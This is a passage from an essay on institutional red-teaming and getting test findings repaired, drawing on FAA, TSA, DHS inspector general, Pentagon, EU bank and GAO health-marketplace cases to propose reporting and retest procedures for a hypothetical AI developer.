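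The inspector general compared the results before and after August 1999 and found the failure rate slightly higher afterwards. He concluded that Boivin had a legitimate purpose. But according to Dzakovic, most of the team ignored the instruction, and the testers were also switching to objects that were harder to spot. If so, comparing the two periods could easily hide a real effect of giving notice. Suppose screeners failed on 80% of trips before the change. Suppose the team then gave notice on two of its next 20 trips, and screeners failed on neither of those but on 90% of the rest, because the objects were harder to spot. The overall failure rate would have risen to 81%, even though notice had prevented failures on both trips where the team gave it.

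A fairer comparison would have used equally difficult objects on trips with and without notice. The inspector general reasonably replied that two trips were too few for a firm conclusion, and that Dzakovic had also taken part in missions with perfect results before the change. He agreed that advance notice broke the team's charter, but thought that Boivin, who had written the charter, was entitled to change it, though he called doing so by email poor practice.

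In a third dispute, Dzakovic said that during a test in San Juan in 1998, an airline manager told his colleague, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security." He said that Boivin told him to leave the remark out of his report. The remark is not in the report, but the colleague did not remember hearing it, and Boivin denied giving any such order. If testers had been required to record important remarks word for word on the same day, in a log their manager couldn't edit, investigators would not have had to rely on three people's memories.

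### Mismanagement or suppression

The Office of Special Counsel wrote that the investigation had substantiated the core of Dzakovic's complaint, which was that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the Red Team and so created a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The investigation did not substantiate his claim that managers had deliberately covered up or suppressed the findings.

The wording of a finding can become harsher as well as softer as it passes up from one office to the next, and this verdict became harsher. The inspector general had written of "programmatic weaknesses". The Special Counsel, Elaine Kaplan, called the same facts gross mismanagement, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) put those words in the headline of its press release. Her phrase fairly describes an agency that collected alarming results for a decade without tracking repairs, but readers should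 know that it is her judgement.

Dzakovic agreed with the finding of mismanagement but rejected the other findings. He called the inquiry into his specific allegations superficial and said it understated how far managers had ignored repeated warnings. The inspector general interviewed him again in March 2003 at Kaplan's request, but Kaplan understood that the interview had produced nothing to change the findings. The investigators may have missed some evidence, because one potential witness to the practice of giving advance notice of tests withdrew for fear of retaliation.

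Kaplan thought the distinction mattered less than the result, because aviation security had suffered either way. But it matters a good deal to anyone designing a reporting system. If managers suppress findings, the testers need a recipient whom those managers don't control. If managers lose track of findings, a second recipient may lose track of them too, so the institution needs one named person who follows each fault until someone repairs it. The FAA's records support the second remedy more strongly, though they don't rule out a need for the first.

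The inspector general also found that the FAA told its testers so little about what followed their work that they came to believe nothing did. This belief was wrong in the case of Frankfurt. Testers who think their reports are ignored may put less care into them or take them to outsiders, as Dzakovic did. A senior FAA security official had begun to improve the feedback to the team in early 2001, months before the September 11 attacks.

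TSA took over airport security and promised to track recommendations, but it gave no former Red Team member a place in its new testing programme. It presented this as a way of removing concerns about mismanagement. Kaplan objected that the investigation had found no wrongdoing by the team's members and had blamed people above them. TSA had not named those people or explained what it had done about them, and she found its answer on this unreasonable. Dzakovic complained that his new job was make-work given to him in retaliation, and the Office of Special Counsel was still investigating his complaint when Kaplan wrote. Whatever TSA intended, testers who saw this could conclude that reporting bad news was riskier than ignoring it.

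### A finding that 13 people could read

On 8 July 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, let airline passengers keep their shoes on during screening. Cuffari's undercover auditors then tested airport checkpoints and found that many body scanners could not reliably detect threats hidden in footwear. Cuffari alerted Noem's office in August, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

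On 18 September the department limited who could read a key finding, which it had classified as Top Secret. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on Cuffari's correspondence, Noem approved 13 readers: three members of Congress, two of Cuffari's own staff, seven DHS employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Anyone else needed her written permission. The 13 did not include TSA's leaders, although TSA runs the checkpoints and would have had to make any repairs.

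Secrecy alone did not require withholding the results from TSA. Inspectors general had shared the results of earlier covert airport tests with TSA while keeping them secret. In November 2015 Roth told a House committee that both the committee and the department had received his latest results, which he had classified as Secret, one level below Top Secret. Four years later, in *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), his former office told Congress that it had given its classified reports on four such tests to the department, TSA and the relevant committees.

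The restriction prevented the usual procedure for answering an audit. The department sent no technical comments on the draft, and Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November. The department then had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to state whether it agreed and what it would do. Cuffari wrote to the department in December, February and March but got no answer. In February he asked Noem to lift the restriction, because he had been unable to discuss the substance with TSA since September.

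By then, Noem had told Congress under oath that the department had carried out all of Cuffari's recommendations. On 4 March, Cuffari wrote to TSA's acting head that he had received no written or oral evidence of this. Both statements could be true if one of the seven DHS employees had told TSA what to change without revealing why. But Cuffari could not have confirmed the changes, and TSA could hardly judge whether a fix worked without knowing what had failed.

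The department's public defence concerned its shoe policy more than its secrecy. A spokesperson told CBS News that DHS was "confident in our multilayered security approach" and that TSA had run more than 1,000 red team tests in the past year (*Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*). IBTimes UK reports that DHS and TSA called the inspector general's report misleading, claimed to have taken every recommended step, and said that careful risk assessments had preceded the policy change. The department gave no results from the tests, so their number doesn't show whether the scanners work. If the report was misleading, the department could have explained why in the response it owed by 30 January.

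The department's lawyers also briefed some members of Congress about the report instead of leaving that to Cuffari. A former official told CBS News this was "completely inappropriate". In a wider dispute over access to records, the department's general counsel warned Cuffari that notifying Congress could amount to bad faith and come close to misrepresentation. Senator Gary Peters called the warning a threat and opened an inquiry.

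Noem lost her post in March 2026, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* reported that Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded on 3 April that TSA restore the shoe rule, arguing that the agency had broken federal law by missing the 90-day deadline. TSA had still not restored the rule around the 25th anniversary of the September 2001 attacks, when CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* quoted its new administrator as saying the agency was much better at detecting threats. That article does not mention whether TSA's leaders ever got access to the finding.

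### When secrecy is justified

DHS had a good reason to keep the details from the public. Anyone who learned that scanners missed items in shoes could have used the information the next day, while replacing scanners might take years. Some facts are also dangerous only in combination. A list of airports with older scanners and a description of what those scanners miss might each be harmless alone, but a smuggler with both would know which airports to use. TSA has defended its redactions on this ground, according to MeriTalk.

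Almost any fact could be dangerous in combination with some other fact, so whoever wants to remove a sentence should have to name the other fact and describe the harm the two would do together. Otherwise, officials can claim such a danger to hide what merely embarrasses them. MeriTalk also recounts that in 2014, members of both parties on a House committee accused TSA of using one of its secrecy labels to hide embarrassing information.

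A short list of readers reduces the risk of a leak. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking a finding, the chance of at least one leak is 12% with 13 readers and 63% with 100. Adding three TSA officials to the 13 would have raised it only to 15%. The 1% is invented, and people under pressure may leak more often, but the comparison shows that an institution gains little secrecy by excluding the few people who can repair the fault.

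Leaving findings out of a report may make a leak more likely, since people who can't raise a problem inside an institution have more reason to raise it outside. The results of the 2015 airport checkpoint tests reached the press, and according to CBS News the Secretary of Homeland Security then ordered mass retraining and an overhaul of screening. The leak may have sped up those reforms, but it also let anyone planning an attack learn that checkpoints had missed most mock weapons.

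The example company has reasons to keep some findings private. An executive who wanted to bury a result could take advantage of knowing that nobody can reach the risk committee at weekends. The details of the invented scores should also stay private if the company plans to use similar ones again, and staff who made mistakes have a claim to privacy. None of these reasons justifies keeping the overall figures from the directors, and most no longer apply once the company has fixed the faults. Every restriction should therefore have an end date, after which somebody must justify renewing it.

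### Getting the report to the board intact

The simplest protection is to send the same report to two people at the same time. At the example company, these could be the chair of the audit committee, who ordered the test, and a second director who was not one of its subjects. If one holds the report back, the other will know. Two recipients who depend on the chief executive offer little more protection than one. At least one recipient should also be able to order the repair. The shoe finding had 13 readers in several branches of government, but none of them ran TSA.

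A deadline for responding protects a report only if missing it has a consequence. Federal rules gave DHS 90 days to respond, and the department did not respond in that time. The example company's mandate could require the chair to send the report to the full board if management has not responded by day 30, with a blank page where the response should be. The clock should start when the testers deliver the report, because an executive could delay a deadline that started with his own approval.

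People whom the report criticises should be able to correct its facts. The testers may have misread a log, for example, and reported that an engineer received a score at 4 a.m. when it arrived at 4 p.m. But people can also use the chance to comment to bargain over the conclusions. The company can prevent this by having them submit each correction in writing and having the testers accept or reject it, with a reason, in an appendix. If a correction changes a number, the conclusion may have to change too, but the testers should decide how.

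Management's view belongs in a separate document. If the head of deployment thinks the release requests were unfair, he should say so under his own name, and the directors should read both accounts. When testers and managers negotiate a joint text, the directors may never learn of the disagreement. Cuffari followed the better practice in his dispute over access. When he complained to Congress, he attached the letter from the general counsel's office to his own, as the office had asked.

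An outside lawyer should hold a sealed copy of the full report as the testers first delivered it, so that anyone who suspects later changes can compare the two versions. The sealed copy mainly works as a deterrent, because people are less likely to soften a paragraph if someone else has the original. This safeguard fails if only the chief executive can open the copy, so the mandate should give that right to each of the two directors and to the lead tester.

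The timetable could look like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The testers send identical copies, marked as uncorrected, to the two directors and a sealed copy to the lawyer |
| 10 | The last corrections of fact arrive |
| 14 | The testers deliver the final report, with every correction and their decision on it |
| 30 | Management delivers its separate response |
| 31 | The chair gives both to the full board, or the report alone if management has not answered |

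If directors receive an uncorrected report, they may remember its mistakes even after seeing the corrections. But if the testers waited for corrections, the people they criticise would see the findings before anyone independent did. The company can tolerate a few early mistakes, as long as nobody disciplines an employee or halts a product based on a draft.

### Terms for outside testers

An outside firm may want to publish its findings, and the company will want to remove some of them. The two sides should agree on terms before the test, when neither knows who will be embarrassed. The company could reserve the right to redact names, passwords and weaknesses it has not yet fixed, but it should not be allowed to remove the number of tests, the number of failures or the testers' overall conclusion.

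The firm should also be allowed to disclose certain facts, whatever else the company removes: who paid for the work, which records the firm requested but did not get, whether the company stopped any test, and whether the firm stands by the published version. These facts would not help an attacker, but they let readers distinguish a company that passed from one that refused to be examined.

Each published version should include a redaction statement from the testers describing how much the company removed, from which parts, and on what grounds. The testers should also say whether the missing passages would change a reader's view of the result, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the company removed a password or evidence of a failure. That judgement is unreliable if the company can edit it, or if the testing firm softens it in the hope of being hired again. A second reviewer, paid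 in advance and ineligible for further work, could read the full version and confirm the statement. This would add expense and another person who might leak the contents, which seems worthwhile for a test whose results will reassure the public but excessive for a routine check of the hotline.

The firm also needs a way to report when someone blocks its work. US inspectors general have something like this. According to Cuffari's letter, the law lets a department refuse him records only if a statute expressly limits an inspector general's access or the Secretary invokes a special power to protect national security and similar interests. If she invokes that power, she must give him her reasons in writing, and he must inform the President and Congress and state whether he agrees. He wrote that no Secretary had ever sent him such a notice.

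The procedure is sensible because it permits secrecy but makes somebody sign for it. Its weakness is that an official who doesn't reply never triggers it. Cuffari had to rely on a different provision, which called for regular reports to Congress about obstruction. He conceded that it was technically no longer in force but claimed an "inherent obligation" to write anyway, which a less courageous inspector general might not have done. He also disclosed that Noem had asked for a list of all his pending work, including criminal investigations, to consider whether to terminate any of it.

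The example company can copy the useful part. Its mandate should allow the testers to tell the second director, at any time and without anyone's permission, that somebody has refused them records, delayed their report or restricted its readers. They need not reveal the finding itself. Cuffari's unclassified letter likewise told six senior members of Congress that the department was obstructing his office, but it disclosed no classified results. The mandate should also count ten days without an answer as a refusal.

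### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

These measures can only deliver a finding to someone with the power to act on it. Noem's office received the warning about shoes within weeks of the policy change. Cuffari had sent it as what Duckworth described as a rare "Seven-Day Letter", a notice for urgent findings. No subordinate had softened or misdirected it, but according to Duckworth, the department took no corrective action.

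FAA headquarters received a written report on every Red Team mission. The agency responded to some of these reports with letters, training and fines, but none of this produced a lasting improvement. Dzakovic says that in 1998 he also sent a memo through his superiors to the head of the agency and never got a reply, though he does not establish whether the memo reached the agency's head.

A recipient may have good reasons to do nothing. The testers may be wrong, the repair may cost more than the fault, or another safeguard may already cover the gap. DHS made the last argument when it claimed to have several layers of security. A board could properly accept such an argument if someone showed that the other layers would catch what the first one missed. But outsiders can't tell a considered decision to accept a risk from neglect unless somebody writes the decision down.

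In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko lists as a best practice that an institution must be willing to hear bad news from its red team and to plan how it will deal with the weaknesses. A contract can't create that willingness, but a board can expose a lack of it. At the example company, the chair could require a signed answer to every finding within 30 days. The person responsible would have to accept the finding and set a date for fixing it, dispute it with evidence, or accept the risk and explain why. A director who chose to leave the risk committee unreachable at weekends would then have to sign that decision, and her colleagues could ask her about it before the next launch.

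## Fixing the faults and testing again

When a manager accepts a finding and sets a date for the repair, the board has only his word that the repair will happen. Somebody has to follow each fault until a new test shows that the repair works, which the FAA failed to do after Frankfurt. The example company's plan might look like this:

| Fault | Owner | Safeguard until the repair | Repair | Retest |
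|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings stall before they reach the safety officer | Head of evaluation | An engineer reads out every score over the limit at a daily meeting | The system alerts the officer automatically | New invented scores from all four teams |
| The risk committee is out of reach at weekends | Chair of the risk committee | No launches from Saturday to Monday | Alerts to members' phones, with a named deputy for each member | Scores sent to the officer late on a Friday |
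| Staff start unsigned releases | Head of deployment | A second engineer checks for the signature | Software blocks any release without one | Requests to use other routes, such as an emergency override |
| Reports get no proper answer | Head of compliance | The audit committee's chair sees a weekly count of unanswered reports | A second case handler | New seeded reports on different subjects |

Each fault has one owner, who controls whatever has to change. The head of deployment cannot repair the second fault, because he can't make directors answer their phones. The chair of the audit committee, who ordered the test, keeps the list of faults and is told of every missed deadline. If an owner wants to leave a fault unrepaired, he needs her signature as well as his own, since the repair might inconvenience him. Their decision should expire after a year, or sooner if the facts behind it change.

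The temporary safeguards are cruder than the repairs, but the company can introduce them within days. They also need end dates, because people will find ways around a rule that is tiresome, and one that is easy to live with removes the pressure to finish the repair.

The testers and the staff they tested should replay the events together to find the cause of a failure before anyone chooses a fix. Testers working alone can easily misidentify the cause. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a review of TSA's covert tests, describes how testers had to attribute each failure to a screener's lack of knowledge, lack of skill, or failure to see why a procedure mattered. In most of the failures GAO observed, headquarters testers chose the same cause, which they said they picked by default after ruling out the other two. TSA could not safely use such records to decide whether to retrain its screeners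 or change the procedure.

People who had no part in the repair should carry out the retest. An engineer who built the software block will probably test for what she meant it to stop, and she has a reason to hope it passes. GAO compared results from thousands of TSA tests run by airport and headquarters staff in 2017 and 2018. Screeners did better when their own airport ran the tests, and the gap was larger than TSA's quality standard allowed. They passed every airport-run test that GAO watched but failed numerous headquarters tests. TSA later decided that neither set of results was reliable enough for national analysis.

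### Nine weaknesses at TSA

TSA had known for years that it followed up poorly on its own tests. GAO (2008) found that the agency had no systematic way to ensure that it considered its testers' recommendations or to record why it did or didn't act on them. In 2015 TSA set up a central process for tracking security weaknesses, partly because its testers lacked the authority to make other offices help fix them.

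Over the next three years, the testing office entered nine weaknesses into the process, three of them directly about passenger or baggage screening. By September 2018, according to GAO, the process had formally resolved none. TSA had closed one after two years because the office responsible had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. Five of them had owners, but repairs were in progress on only three. The three without owners had waited four, five and seven months for one. TSA officials said all three got owners in September 2018, during GAO's review.

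TSA explained that some repairs needed new technology or the cooperation of many offices, and that changes of leadership had delayed others. These difficulties were real, but the office in charge of enforcing deadlines had not set any. GAO pointed out that TSA could set long deadlines for complex repairs and adjust them later. The count also somewhat understates TSA's work, because its testers had helped other offices put temporary measures in place. In one case they helped issue guidance after finding that explosives specialists were using equipment incorrectly to clear passengers.

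TSA's testers sometimes tried out a repair, but only after the agency had closed the case. The example company should retest before closing a case. If a retest fails after closure, someone has to reopen a case that everybody has stopped working on and admit that closing it was a mistake.

TSA rewrote its rules within months of the review. The new rules gave a committee 60 days to name an owner and set an action plan for each weakness. Each weakness also got an executive sponsor and a quarterly review, and missed deadlines were reported to TSA's leaders. GAO has since closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented. For the two on deadlines and monitoring, it cited the new charter, which is evidence of better design. GAO didn't say in its published reasons whether TSA had repaired any of the eight open weaknesses.

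More testing would not have fixed TSA's weaknesses. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* records that all four of the inspector general's covert tests since 2014 had found weaknesses. John Roth told a House subcommittee that one round of alarming checkpoint results did not surprise TSA, because its own tests had shown much the same, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. In June 2019, 37 recommendations to TSA were still outstanding, some from 2014, according to BloombergQuint's *Democrats Grill TSA on Security as Resources Shifted to Border*. An institution with this many known faults should probably fund repairs before more tests.

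### The Pentagon's red teams

The US Defense Department has red teams that attack its own networks. The department's inspector general (DoD OIG) checked in *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) whether the department had corrected problems found in an audit seven years earlier. The department had no organisation responsible for making sure that its commands and agencies dealt with the weaknesses the red teams found, and no process for holding them accountable. According to Nextgov's *DOD's Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon's Watchdog Says* (2020), the department agreed with every recommendation.

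Despite agreement, the public record of the audit by DoD OIG (2020) lists four recommendations as open. One is for US Southern Command to rank its unrepaired weaknesses, fix the high-risk ones immediately and put any it can't fix yet on a plan approved by the commander. The other three concern the red teams' staffing, training and tools.

The department as a whole also has a poor record, though its figures cover cybersecurity audits of every kind. According to DoD OIG, by August 2020 it had taken the steps needed to close 197 of 656 recommendations, or 30%. Some of the 459 still open dated from 2011, but others came from reports issued only in 2020, so 30% is not the share that the department will eventually carry out.

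### Repair plans and attestations for EU banks

EU rules for bank tests set a timetable for repairs, which TSA's process lacked. After active testing ends, the testers and defenders have ten weeks to finish reviewing the attack together and to hold an exercise on things the testers could not try. The ECB suggests asking what the testers could have achieved with more time, and what would have happened if they had taken a different route. Discussing these questions can reveal faults related to those the test found, before anyone designs a repair that is too narrow.

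The authority then checks that both sides' reports are complete. Once it confirms this, the bank has eight weeks to submit a repair plan. For each finding, the European Commission requires the plan to cover:

- the shortcoming and its root cause
- the proposed repair, its priority and its expected completion date
- the staff or departments responsible
- the risks of not making the repair and, where relevant, of making it

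The last item is particularly useful because the bank must describe what it would be accepting if it did nothing. But the plan may arrive 18 weeks or more after testing ends, so a bank with a serious fault needs a temporary safeguard long before then. The plan also doesn't have to include a retest.

After approving the plan and a summary of the test, the authority issues the attestation. It states the test's dates, the critical functions it covered, any others the bank had promised to test but did not, whether the bank used its own employees as testers, and which documents the authority examined. It certifies only that the test followed the rules, not that the bank kept the testers out or has fixed any faults.

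The ECB says the tests do not end in a pass or a fail and are "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". Supervisors may follow up on the repairs, but the framework largely lets each authority decide what the supervisors' role is. A customer or director who sees an attestation should therefore also ask for the repair plan and evidence that someone has tested the finished repairs.

### Invented applicants for health insurance

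Repeated tests can show whether a fault remains after repairs. GAO has tested the US government's health insurance marketplace in two rounds about a decade apart. The marketplace sells private insurance, and the government pays part or all of the premium for people who qualify. The marketplaces approved fictitious applicants that GAO created in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In the tests GAO reported in September 2016, nearly all the applicants kept their coverage after sending false documents or none.

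GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results from a new round of tests. In October 2024, investigators applied for insurance in the names of four invented people, using Social Security numbers the government had never issued. Two applied on the HealthCare.gov website and two by telephone through insurance brokers. The marketplace gave all four fully subsidised cover for the last two months of the year, at a cost of about $2,350 a month. It told one applicant that it had confirmed his income from documents, although GAO had sent none.

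GAO then sought 2025 coverage for 20 invented people, including the original four. The marketplace approved 19, and investigators abandoned the other application when a broker stopped responding. The marketplace later cancelled one policy for lack of proof of citizenship. The other 18 were still active in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

GAO calls both sets of results "generally consistent" with its earlier tests, but its applicants were not a representative sample, so the results can't show how common fraud is or whether it has grown. The marketplace had also changed between rounds. Since 2021, larger subsidies had let many people on low incomes pay no premium. The 2024 applicants used a special enrolment period for people on low incomes, which required no proof of income before enrolment and has since ended. The results are best read as evidence that an invented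 person could still enrol, despite whatever repairs the government had made.

One of those repairs was introduced in October 2024, when the agency that runs the marketplace began to require verifiable Social Security numbers on applications that brokers submitted through certain websites. The websites flagged both of GAO's false numbers. Both brokers then got round the check by telephoning the marketplace's call centre, without the applicants on the line, and the applications went through.

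### Testing more than the repaired path

The example company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its new software blocks any release without the safety officer's signature, and the testers repeat their eight requests. Staff can't start any of them, so the company closes the finding. But engineers have an emergency override for repairing a broken service at night. The testers miss it because they repeat only the old requests, though a manager under deadline would soon discover it.

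The retest should include three kinds of event. Some should repeat the original closely enough to show whether the repair works at all. Others should change one detail, such as using a different excuse or a public holiday instead of a weekend. The rest should try to cause the same harm by another route, such as the override or a contractor who can release a model. If staff fail only the last kind, the repair may work but cover too few routes.

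Varying the events also makes it harder for staff to learn the test's pattern. If every invented score arrives late on a Friday, engineers will learn to take extra care at that time. The European Commission requires at least three scenarios in each bank test, and the proposed scenarios must differ in the attackers and methods they imitate. At most one may involve a threat not based on current intelligence, which lets a bank prepare for something new without making the whole test speculative.

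This variety makes results from different events hard to compare over time. The example company could keep a third of its events similar from one test to the next, with new names and details, and change the rest. TSA took the opposite approach in March 2020, when it introduced Index Testing, according to GAO. Specially trained teams use standard test items at a selection of airports, so that TSA can track how often screeners detect particular threats. Standard tests suit an agency that wants to measure a trend, as long as other testers keep looking for new weaknesses.

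### How often to repeat a test

A retest of one repair can be small and should come soon, perhaps two months after the owner says the repair is finished, when the staff will have gone back to their usual habits. A full test costs much more and uses up some of the staff's patience.

Banks usually test every three years because of that expense, but that is probably too long for an AI developer whose release process may change several times between tests. A full test every 18 months or so, on dates that staff can't predict, seems more reasonable. The company should bring the next test forward after a major change, such as a new safety officer, a merger of two evaluation teams or new hotline software. Between tests, it can check its records of real warnings and releases, which costs little and doesn't require deceiving anyone.

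The company should be careful about claiming progress from two small tests. If five of 12 invented scores reached the committee in time before the repair and nine of 12 did after it, luck alone would produce an improvement that large about 11% of the time. The logs would help, because if they showed that the new alerts reached all the members' phones on a Saturday, the company would know that the repair had worked in those cases.

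The company should also retest the teams that passed, because retesting only the teams that failed would make almost any training look effective. Suppose it retrains only the deployment group that obeyed both improper requests. That group will probably do better next time even if the training was useless, because part of its bad result was bad luck. The group that refused both requests may do worse, because it was partly lucky the first time.

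### Does testing lead to lasting improvement?

The most direct public evidence comes from TSA. By early 2016, the agency had analysed covert tests by its own staff and the inspector general, and found that X-ray operators struggled to judge certain kinds of objects. It developed new procedures for screening bags, such as having passengers take out electronics larger than a mobile phone, and tried them at many airports. GAO reports that detection improved in the trial and that TSA then adopted the procedures nationwide.

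This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. TSA was judging its own procedures, and GAO's public account doesn't give detection rates, describe a comparison group or report whether the improvement lasted. The trial also tested the new procedures rather than the value of covert testing. Covert tests helped TSA find the problem, but TSA might also have found it by watching its operators at work.

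The other cases, including the Veterans Crisis Line, are no more conclusive. Invented applicants still got health insurance a decade after GAO first used them to test the marketplace. Testing therefore doesn't guarantee that faults get fixed, but the marketplace might have been worse without it.

A regulator could get better evidence by choosing at random which institutions to test first. Suppose it covertly tests 20 of 40 banks this year and helps them repair what it finds. Next year, a different team tests all 40 with a scenario none of them has seen. If the first 20 do clearly better, testing and repair together probably caused the difference. The regulator would have to keep this year's lessons from the other 20 until then, which would be wrong for any fault that put their customers in immediate danger.
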